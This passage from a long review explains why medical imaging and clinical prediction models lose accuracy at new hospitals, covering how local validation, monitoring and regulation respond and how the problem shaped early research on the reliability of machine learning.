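Many of the external datasets were small, so chance affected individual results. With 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, for example, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.03. But chance alone should raise the AUC about as often as it lowers it, and the AUC fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms while rising by that much for only four.

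Some of these drops in accuracy may partly reflect inflated internal scores instead of dataset shift. CheXNet, a 2017 paper on pneumonia detection, originally split its data by image instead of by patient, so X-rays of the same person could appear in both the training and test sets and inflate the test score.

The 86 algorithms are also not a random sample. AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation* describes a Korean review in which only 6% of radiology AI studies had used external data. Teams that run external tests may be more careful than most, and they may not publish their worst results, which would make the figures for the 86 algorithms too optimistic. But a surprising failure can be easier to publish than an unremarkable success, which would bias the figures the other way. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the 81% applies to published research algorithms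 and is not the probability that the next algorithm a hospital buys will lose accuracy there.

An external dataset can also be too easy. The algorithm with the largest gain in the review was tested on a public set of breast ultrasound images with very straightforward cases, according to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*. Neither the size of the development dataset nor the number of institutions that contributed to it predicted the change in performance, and Yu and colleagues found no other study characteristic that did. They reviewed only 86 algorithms, which were very different from one another, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

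Other reviews point the same way:

- *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a review of 535 studies from 2015 to 2019, could compare internal and external results in 77 of them. Performance fell by 6% on average, and the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.
- *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, covers only six studies. All six models did somewhat worse on external data, often with the largest drop in specificity. One was a fracture detector trained on younger patients and tested on older ones.
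- *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* gives a pooled AUC of 0.93 for internal tests and 0.90 for external ones. The two figures come from different sets of studies, so the difference is not a measured drop.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the type of data. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a 2026 review, reports that models using brain scans or brain-wave recordings mostly kept their accuracy at new sites, while several using speech or handwriting lost a lot. One model's balanced accuracy fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training data.

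### Why some loss is normal

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that we should expect even meticulously trained clinical models to lose accuracy at new sites. They separate causes that developers can control from causes inherent in how hospitals produce data.

The controllable causes include overfitting, leaked information, inconsistent definitions and using a model to answer the wrong question. As an example of the last, researchers in 1997 trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would survive with hospital care, hoping to use it to decide whom to send home. Patients with asthma survived unusually often, but only because doctors tended to send them straight to intensive care. The model's predictions for these patients were right only if they were treated in hospital, so relying on it to send them home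 would have been dangerous.

The case for expecting failure rests on the inherent causes. A disease has causes C and effects E in the body, and the relation between them and the diagnosis Y is much the same everywhere. But hospitals don't record C and E directly. They record observations O, such as X-rays, laboratory results and billing codes, and local practice determines which tests staff order, when they order them and which machines they use. If T is the site, then

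P(Y | C, E) is the same at every site, but P(Y | O) depends on T

A model can learn only from the data it is given. With enough data, it will learn what a weekend test or an order from a particular doctor tends to mean at that site, because this improves its predictions. Lasko and colleagues don't regard this as cheating, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why.

The problem is much older than deep learning. In 1961, Homer Warner built what Lasko and colleagues call the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, and it failed on data from elsewhere. Twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that anyone could use one site's data to build a diagnostic system that worked at others, because the prevalence and presentation of diseases varied so much between places.

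An experiment by de Fauw and colleagues supports the distinction between what a model learns about disease and what it learns about local practice. In their system, one network mapped the layers of the retina in a three-dimensional scan, and a second used the map to decide whether the patient needed a specialist. The system's error rate was 5.5% on scans from the type of machine it was trained on and 46% on scans from another type. Retraining only the first network on the new machine's scans reduced the error rate to 3%, so what the second network had learned about disease still applied.

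Lasko and colleagues know of no experiment that measures how much of the usual loss is inherent and how much is avoidable. Yu's figures support a moderate version of their argument, that some loss is normal. A large loss isn't inevitable, since performance changed by less than 0.05 for nearly half the algorithms.

### Identical training, different models

Neural networks start training from random numbers set by a value called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure **underspecified** if it can produce many models that do equally well on an internal test but behave differently elsewhere (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020).

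For example, suppose a real sign of disease, u, and a mark left by the scanner, v, always agree in the training images. A model might calculate the score

αu + (1 − α)v

Because u = v in the internal data, the score equals u for any α, and every such model gets the same internal test result. At a new hospital where v is unrelated to disease, a model with α = 1, which uses only u, works as well as before, while a model with α = 0, which uses only v, does no better than chance. The training data do not determine α, so its value may depend on the random seed used in training.

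Underspecification differs from the hospital shortcut in the pneumonia networks. That shortcut lowered the training loss, so every copy of the network would tend to learn it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Retraining the same network with new seeds helps tell the two problems apart, because a structural failure should recur in every copy, while underspecification makes some copies fail more than others.

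Researchers trained ten copies of a diabetic retinopathy model that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. They tested the copies on 3,712 standard images and on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera's images than on the standard ones, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with that camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received.

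A similar experiment with ten copies of a skin-disease model was less conclusive. The researchers checked whether accuracy within each skin type varied more between copies than it would in a random group of patients of the same size:

| Fitzpatrick skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stands out, and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value this low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

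The effect is clearer in 50 copies of one network trained on everyday photographs. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted its score on the pixelated ones.

Developers who use methods for removing shortcuts face the same difficulty, because they still have to choose among the corrected models. On one dataset, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that corrected models with similar validation scores could differ noticeably on test data. Some did worse than the uncorrected model.

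### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

A model can also be unreliable for one group of patients without this showing in its average score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this **hidden stratification**. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several visibly different kinds of case, and testers can't measure accuracy on each kind unless someone has labelled them separately.

Their main example is the pneumothorax network that did much better on patients with chest drains. When it flagged an X-ray with a drain, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for X-rays without one.

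To see how the average can mislead, suppose a test set contains 1,000 pneumothoraces, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and a hospital is choosing between two networks:

| | Detected, with drain | Detected, without drain | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 82% |
| Network B | 760 of 800 (95%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 83% |

Network B has the better overall score, but it misses 30 more of the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

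Subgroups can also be hard for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. A network for hip fractures detected 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed every subtle fracture, its overall sensitivity would still have been about 93%.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can label every important kind of case in advance, but this takes a lot of work and they may overlook one. A radiologist can look for patterns in a model's errors, which is how Oakden-Rayner noticed the drains, but rare subgroups are easy to miss. Finally, software can group similar images and compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the group with many errors had drains, compared with 84% in the group with few. This method found no meaningful subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays.

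Hospitals usually compare groups they already record, such as age or sex. These comparisons can't reveal problems linked to unrecorded properties of the image, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that training methods such as GroupDRO also usually require someone to identify the groups first.

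### When internal and external accuracy rise together

There is also good evidence that internal scores are informative. For *Accuracy on the Line*, researchers tested thousands of models, from simple classifiers to modern networks, and found that those with higher internal accuracy usually had higher external accuracy too. The relation was close to a straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(external accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(internal accuracy) + b

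Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, and a and b depend on the two datasets. The line explained 98% of the variation among 162 models for satellite images. For wildlife camera images, it explained 88% among 66 networks first trained on ImageNet and 54% among 63 trained from scratch.

This is compatible with the losses Yu and colleagues found. If a = 1 and b = −0.5, a model with 90% internal accuracy would have 78% external accuracy, and a model with 95% would have 87%. Both models lose accuracy, but the second is still more accurate than the first. Internal accuracy can therefore rank models correctly without predicting their accuracy at a new site.

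Internal test accuracy reliably predicts which model will do better at a new hospital only if the models' scores differ enough. A model with 95% accuracy will probably beat one with 70%, but developers often have to choose among candidates that are nearly tied. The model copies in D'Amour's experiments were nearly tied, and their internal scores were a poor guide to which would do better under new conditions.

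Tissue slides are an exception to the general pattern. On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals, models with 95% internal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model type's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so the random seed was not the only cause.

### Images on which better models do worse

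A strong correlation between internal and external accuracy can still hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to recognise chest X-rays with no finding. The training images came from four public collections and the external images from MIMIC-CXR in Boston. Across all 71,433 external images, the correlation between internal and external accuracy was 0.86.

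The researchers then recorded which images each model classified correctly, and searched for a subset of a given size on which the correlation was as low as possible. On one subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models with higher internal accuracy tended to do worse on these X-rays.

It may seem impossible for better models to do worse on most of the images and still do better overall. An invented example shows how it can happen, if network B has the higher internal accuracy:

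| | Selected 55,000 images | Other 16,433 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 78% | 60% | 74% |
| Network B | 76% | 80% | 77% |

A large gain on the smaller group outweighs a small loss on the larger one.

Several checks make it unlikely that the negative correlation is just an artefact of the researchers' search for one. They chose the subset using some models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets had a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so the effect isn't simply due to difficult or mislabelled images. The chosen subset also differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race, and in how often the X-rays showed medical devices or certain conditions of the lung lining.

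Such subsets made up about a quarter of the images in a wildlife camera test, about a quarter at one Camelyon17 hospital, and 40% at another. In a test on sketches of everyday objects, the largest made up only 6%.

MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes the chest X-ray result as showing that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another. That sounds more alarming than the correlation alone justifies. A correlation of −0.60 reflects the order of the models but not how much accuracy the better ones lost, which could be as little as the two points in the example above. The method also needs hundreds of models and a correct label for every external image, so a hospital could not easily use it to choose a product.

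Others have argued that relying on a feature is not a mistake if it helps on average at a new site. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that the feature may help on average only because the training and test data share the same bias, and that relying on it still leaves some patients worse off.

Models that are more accurate on data like their training data are usually also more accurate on data from elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse this correlation, and that shortcuts can reverse it too. These conditions are common in medical imaging, where software often extracts the labels from written reports and every image carries traces of the machine that took it.

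## Local testing, monitoring and regulation

A model that performs well at one outside hospital may perform poorly at the next, so some researchers want every hospital to test a model on its own patients before use and at intervals afterwards. The first test carries little risk if the hospital runs the model without showing anyone its output. Later checks are harder because confirmed diagnoses arrive late and a model that changes treatment also changes the records used to judge it. EU law makes manufacturers responsible for monitoring their products, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has mostly issued non-binding advice on dataset shift.

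### Recurring local validation

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose replacing the single external test with "recurring local validation". They argue that an external test supports claims only about one hospital's patients during one period, and that researchers often choose the external dataset because it is convenient. Many models also use data about how a hospital delivers care, which differs between sites. They would question how a model for predicting readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

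Their proposal has four steps:

1. Before using a model, the hospital tests it on its own past records.
2. The hospital runs the model on new patients without showing staff the output, then compares the predictions with what happened.
3. Developers fine-tune the model on the data from this trial period.
4. Once the model is in use, the hospital keeps checking its performance and updates it when necessary.

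Software companies already manage many of their models this way. Epic moved toward this approach when it let hospitals fine-tune the second version of its sepsis model.

Youssef and colleagues do not specify how often to repeat the tests, how many patients to include, what score is good enough or who should pay. They suggest that external validation may not be necessary, which seems too strong. A hospital often has to choose a product before it has any local results, and tests at other hospitals are then the best evidence available. A local test can also miss a shortcut that works locally, such as networks' use of chest drains to detect collapsed lungs.

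### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions about new patients in real time, but the doctors treating them don't see the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
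|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, image format corrected | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first trial, the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs restored most of the lost performance without any new training data.

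The researchers then added the first trial's images to the training data and ran a second trial. The model's ranking was good, but only about one in five of the kidneys it flagged needed surgery.

Doctors don't see the predictions in a silent trial, so it can't show how they would respond to them. Their response can matter as much as the model's accuracy, as the experiment with dermatologists and primary-care doctors showed. But the predictions also can't influence treatment, so the outcomes are a fair test of the model.

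### Detecting a shift without diagnoses

A hospital can check for dataset shift before it has any diagnoses by comparing new images with reference images. A two-sample test measures how surprising the differences would be if both sets came from the same distribution. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three such tests on retinal photographs. The best one overall trains a network to distinguish the two sets:

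1. Collect reference images from the data used to validate the model, and new images from the place where it is in use.
2. Set aside part of each collection.
3. Train a network on the rest to tell reference images from new ones.
4. Try the network on the images set aside. If nothing has changed, it can only guess.

In the simplest version, the test statistic is the network's accuracy. With 500 images of each kind set aside, guessing has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 53% accuracy, so a higher accuracy is evidence of a shift.

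The researchers used 130,486 photographs from hospitals in California and trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy. Its sensitivity for disease that needs referral was 66%, too low for clinical use, but they needed the model only to study shifts. They then simulated shifts by limiting the new images to one group at a time. The middle column gives the number of images needed from each collection.

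| New images show only | Detection by the classifier-based test | Model's sensitivity in this group |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes photographed too poorly to grade | Every time, with 100 for training and about 50 for testing | Not measurable |
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | Every time, with 500 and 100 | 82% |
| Eyes photographed at the lowest acceptable quality | Every time, with 500 and 500 | 66% |
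| Women | 79% of the time, with 30,000 and 500 | 66% |

A shift that is easy to detect is not necessarily harmful. The test easily detected a change to patients with other conditions, but the model's sensitivity was higher in that group. Its accuracy in assigning exact grades was slightly lower, at 84% versus 87% overall. The change to women was very hard to detect and made no difference to sensitivity.

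Sensitivity appeared to vary more with ethnicity, from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients. The 50% figure is uncertain because only about 45 of the Native American patients' photographs showed disease that needed referral.

After detecting a shift, the manufacturer or hospital has to find out whether the shift has made the model less accurate. Koch and colleagues recommend looking for a cause, such as new equipment or a change in the patients, and then reassessing the risks. The most direct check is to have specialists diagnose a sample of the new images and compare their answers with the model's. A weekly test with the 5% false-alarm rate in this study would produce two or three false alarms a year at each hospital, even if nothing changed.

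The simulated shifts were also extreme, since every new image came from one group. When the researchers increased the share of low-quality images more gradually, the tests detected the change less often.

### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied similar monitoring to hospital records instead of images. They used data on 143,049 patients admitted to seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020, and trained a model to predict which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. Their test compared the distribution of the model's predictions on the reference data with the distribution on the new data, so it did not require knowing who had died.

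The test detected a shift when a model trained at community hospitals ran at academic ones, but not in the other direction. It also detected shifts at one hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots). It found no shift when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage. It detected no shift from COVID-19 over the pandemic period as a whole, but it did detect one in April 2020, during the first wave.

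Some of these shifts came with large losses:

- Moving from community to academic hospitals lowered the AUC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older.
- The changes in blood tests lowered it by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease.
- The change in BNP testing lowered it by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 on average. Community hospitals got slightly better results from a model trained only on community hospital data, and fine-tuning with more of that data made the model worse at academic hospitals.

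The researchers also simulated a model that retrained itself whenever the test detected a shift. They report that its AUC during the pandemic was 0.44 higher than an unchanged model's. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model's would have been at most 0.56, close to chance. That is hard to reconcile with the study's other results, which include AUCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the main disease groups reported and no overall shift during the pandemic. Retraining plausibly helped, but the size of the gain needs checking. The researchers also appear to have chosen the retraining schedule using the same period on which they evaluated it.

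### Late diagnoses and altered outcomes

Retraining and accuracy checks both have to wait for confirmed outcomes. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) gives the typical delays for four systems in routine use. The hospital knew within 1 to 3 days whether a patient had gone to intensive care, but it took 3 to 14 days to confirm sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm the diagnoses made by an outpatient system.

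Treatment can also change the outcome that the model predicted. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra care. A model flags 80 of them, along with 90 of the other 900. If doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent half of the expected deteriorations, the records change as follows:

| | Doctors ignore the alerts | Doctors act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who deteriorate | 100 | 60 |
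| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 90 | 130 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 47% | 24% |

The model is the same in both columns and has helped 40 people, but it looks much worse in the second. Retraining it on those records could teach it that the warning signs are less dangerous than they are. The error can also make a model look better than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that later count as evidence of sepsis.

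### Four systems in routine use

Kopanitsa followed the four systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation, which did not change the models or their thresholds during that time. Besides AUC, he measured the **calibration slope**, which is the b in

log odds of the outcome = a + b × (log odds predicted by the model)

A slope of 1 is ideal. A lower slope means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71, for example, if the model gives one patient ten times the odds of another, the true ratio is only about five.

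| | AUC before use | AUC after six months | Slope before use | Slope in first six months | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alert | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis alert | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from CT or MRI | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

During the first six months, the AUCs of the first three systems fell by only 0.01 while their calibration was already getting worse. A hospital that monitored only AUC would have noticed the problem later.

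Poor calibration was more closely associated with missing or delayed data than with changes in patients' demographics. Hospitals can measure missing data immediately, so Kopanitsa recommends using it as an early warning. This is sensible, but the study does not show that missing data caused the decline in calibration, since both worsened over the same months. The alerts may also have changed some of the outcomes, but for the deterioration alert, the share of patients with the outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, which suggests that any effect was small. The study has a single author, covers one organisation and does not name the systems, so others can't easily check it.

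### Automated adaptation to a new site

*MedAdaptAgent* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early tool that automatically adapts an imaging model to a new hospital. A large language model inspects the imaging model and some local images, then chooses adjustments to try, such as matching the brightness of the images or retraining the last layer. A separate check compares each adapted model with the original and keeps the original unless there is enough evidence of improvement.

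The researchers measured how well the models outlined organs and tumours using the Dice score, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. With 20 labelled local images, the average score across ten tests rose from 0.483 to 0.774, and no model got worse. More than 60% of the total gain came from three models that had almost completely failed at the new site, originally scoring below 0.1. With five labelled images, a simple, fixed fine-tuning method did better on average than the automated tool (0.737 against 0.694), though it made one model worse.

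The tool was less reliable for classification. In 52 decisions about whether to replace a model, it chose a worse one nine times, and the largest loss of AUC was 0.184. Choosing whichever model scored best on the few labelled images led to 13 harmful choices.

All of these tests used existing research images. In the two-dimensional outlining tests, images from the same patient could appear in both the adaptation and test sets, which may have inflated the scores. Gu and colleagues say clinical use of the tool would require independent local validation on separate patients.

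### Rules in the United States

The FDA normally reviews a medical device before sale, and a company that wants to make a significant change may need to apply again. This is awkward for a model that needs regular updates. A predetermined change control plan lets the company get approval for future changes in its first application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should contain:

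- a description of the planned changes,
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them,
- an assessment of their effects.

If the FDA accepts a company's predetermined change control plan, the company can make the changes in the plan without another application. A mammography company could, for example, propose how it would reset its threshold after an upgrade to the X-ray machines. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) describes an earlier final version of the guidance, which the agency published in December 2024. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally enforceable.

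The FDA then asked how to monitor devices after approval. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that the usual retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked companies and hospitals which measures they use, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance falls. The request proposed no rules, and comments closed on 1 December 2025.

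In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. It raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the discussion paper also lists silent trials, which it calls "shadow deployment", as one way to confirm that a device works. The discussion paper is not draft guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI*, a news report from a society of regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 responses with competing advice.

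Relying more on evidence gathered after approval would be a large change from current practice. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched for trials of all 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. He could link only 34 to a registered prospective trial, and only three to an evaluation of outcomes such as death or readmission. The search may have missed unregistered studies, but probably too few to change the overall finding.

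### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and correct problems. Koch and colleagues propose their shift tests as one way to meet this duty. A manufacturer that detects a shift would investigate it, and would have to inform the authorities if it decided corrective action was necessary.

The EU AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. Developers must use data that suit the setting where the system will operate and limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. Manufacturers must monitor performance throughout the product's life, and hospitals must monitor the system while they use it.

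These duties do not yet apply. They were due to cover medical devices from 2 August 2027, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, with the later date applying to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Can small hospitals do this work?

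Local validation requires staff who can run a model on stored records, collect diagnoses and work out why accuracy has fallen. Many small hospitals have nobody with these skills. They may also have too few patients to measure accuracy precisely. If 1% of people at a screening clinic have a disease, 5,000 patients will include only about 50 cases. If the model's true sensitivity is 90%, an estimate from 50 cases has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Reducing the margin to three points would take about 38,000 patients.

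One proposal is that manufacturers should do most of the testing and monitoring. Koch and colleagues point out that manufacturers have the technical expertise and, in the EU, the legal responsibility. But they would need access to the hospital's images, which raises privacy questions, and they would be judging their own products.

Another reply is that some checks take little extra work. Tests for dataset shift don't require diagnoses, and many hospital systems already record missing or delayed data. Youssef and colleagues add that a small amount of local data can be enough to fine-tune a model. They cite a model that predicts patients' deterioration, which researchers adapted to COVID-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic. A hospital would still need data from other patients to test the adapted model.

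Small hospitals could also pool their cases, although a combined result might hide a failure at one of them. Software cannot make up for a lack of cases of a rare condition at a single site. Total failures can be detected with far fewer patients. The kidney model in Toronto flagged every image, and a silent trial with a few dozen infants would have revealed this.

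## How these failures shaped research on machine learning reliability

Statisticians had a method for correcting one kind of dataset shift by 2000, long before neural networks failed in hospitals. In 2015 and 2016, organisations worried about catastrophic risks from future AI helped fund research on dataset shift. Failures in hospitals and on wildlife camera images became influential later, and gave researchers a reason to study the problem that does not depend on any view about future AI. Some researchers were motivated both by these failures and by concern about future AI.

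### Dataset shift before deep learning

In 2000, the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira studied covariate shift, in which P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. His remedy was to weight each training example by how common its input is in use, compared with how common it is in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

Because P(y | x) is the same in both settings, the weighted average loss on the training distribution equals the average loss in use:

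E_use[L(y, f(x))] = E_train[w(x) L(y, f(x))]

Suppose a training set has 900 patients under 60 and 100 older ones, but the two age groups are equally common at the hospital that will use the model. Each younger patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and each older patient gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.1, or 5. The weighted average is less precise because a few patients now dominate it. A standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², gives the 1,000 weighted patients an effective sample size of only about 360. If the training set had no older patients, weighting could not correct for their absence.

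Shimodaira found that with plenty of data, the weights matter only if the model is too simple to fit the true relation. A straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. A more flexible model can fit the whole curve. Many of the hospital failures were not pure covariate shift, however, so this result does not show that neural networks would have avoided them by being very flexible. A mark left by a scanner may be associated with pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, and the weights are correct only if such relations stay the same.

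By the late 2000s, researchers were listing spam filtering, robot control, bioinformatics and brain–computer interfaces as uses for these methods. A spam filter trained on a public collection of emails, for example, has to work on one person's inbox. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) brought much of this work together in the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, with Shimodaira among its contributors. According to the publisher's description, dataset shift is present in most practical applications, for reasons ranging from biased experimental design to test conditions that nobody can reproduce.

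This early work suggests that hospital failures did not create the study of dataset shift. It also shows that researchers took the problem seriously without any concern about advanced AI.

### Steinhardt's two questions

By 2015, AI risk had become a public topic, and ten million dollars had been set aside for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial. That year, Jacob Steinhardt, then a PhD student in machine learning, argued in the essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* that AI deserves as much engineering care as other technologies, such as bridges, even in the short term. He also tentatively concluded that much more capable systems would need extra precautions.

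Steinhardt treated dataset shift as an ordinary engineering problem. He argued that developers optimise a model for one distribution, so it can perform arbitrarily badly when that distribution changes. His example was a program that finds names in text, which was 92% accurate on one dataset and 58% accurate on another that looked similar. He expected other researchers to agree that such problems existed, but thought they were putting very little effort into them compared with making models more capable.

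Steinhardt considered extra precautions only for risks that could affect a large share of the world's population, such as AI-aided cyberattacks or a powerful system pursuing too narrow a goal. He wrote that a system that harms a few people would be a legal liability, but perhaps not a reason for a major effort. By that standard, a sepsis alert that misses two-thirds of cases needs better engineering, not extra precautions. His case for studying dataset shift therefore holds even if advanced AI never becomes dangerous, although he took that danger seriously.

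### The 2016 workshops and their sponsors

Steinhardt then helped organise a series of workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild". In the call for papers for the first workshop, in June, Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system that did well in the past will do well on new kinds of input. The motivating examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants, which people expected to use, rather than failures that had already happened.

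The organisers came from both sides. Thomas Dietterich had co-edited the series that included the 2009 book, and told the story of the insect classifier that recognised bubbles. Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from very advanced AI.

The second workshop, in December, featured 29 papers and had a broader programme. Besides robustness and adaptation to new conditions, Steinhardt's call for papers included "value learning", which means getting a system to learn what its users care about. The sponsors it listed were the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker; the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence; and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER says that the workshops "embed safety in the wider field" and give researchers a place to publish.

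This is the most direct evidence that concern about long-term risk supported research on dataset shift, and it predates the 2018 pneumonia and wildlife studies. It does not show how much money was involved or whether the workshop would have happened without it.

An organiser may also have chosen the reasons in a call for papers to suit the audience. Ariel Conn (2016) of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted the talks should cover only short-term issues. An organiser who wanted to attract such researchers had good reason to mention cars and surgery, whatever his own motives.

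ICML's page for the 2017 workshop again names self-driving cars and surgical assistants, and lists distributional shift among the things a system should be robust to. A related 2019 ICML workshop on uncertainty and robustness gives self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as applications that need reliable uncertainty estimates.

### The examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, discuss accidents, which they define as unintended and harmful behaviour that can result from the poor design of AI systems. Steinhardt was one of the six authors. The paper sets out five research problems, and the fifth is robustness to distributional shift. Its examples are:

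- a speech recogniser trained on clear recordings that does badly on noisy ones while remaining highly confident,
- a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory chemicals in an office, or tries to wash an office pet with soap,
- a classifier that gives a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody checks it,
- a language model that produces offensive text it is confident is harmless,
- a system that overloads a power grid because it wrongly concludes that a region needs more electricity.

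The speech recogniser is the only one of these examples that the researchers say they had seen themselves. The medical example is hypothetical. The paper came out in June 2016, before the pneumonia study and the fieldwork in Thailand.

Amodei and colleagues want a model given new data to perform well most of the time and to recognise when it is performing badly. They point out that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without labels from the new setting, so a system that relies on it could fail silently.

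One alternative they describe is to estimate a model's error rate from unlabelled data. Suppose three models each classify patients as ill or healthy, and their errors are independent. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their error rates are e₁ and e₂, they agree on a share of patients equal to

a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). With three models there are three such equations and three unknown error rates. If every model is better than chance, then

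1 − 2e₁ = √[(2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)]

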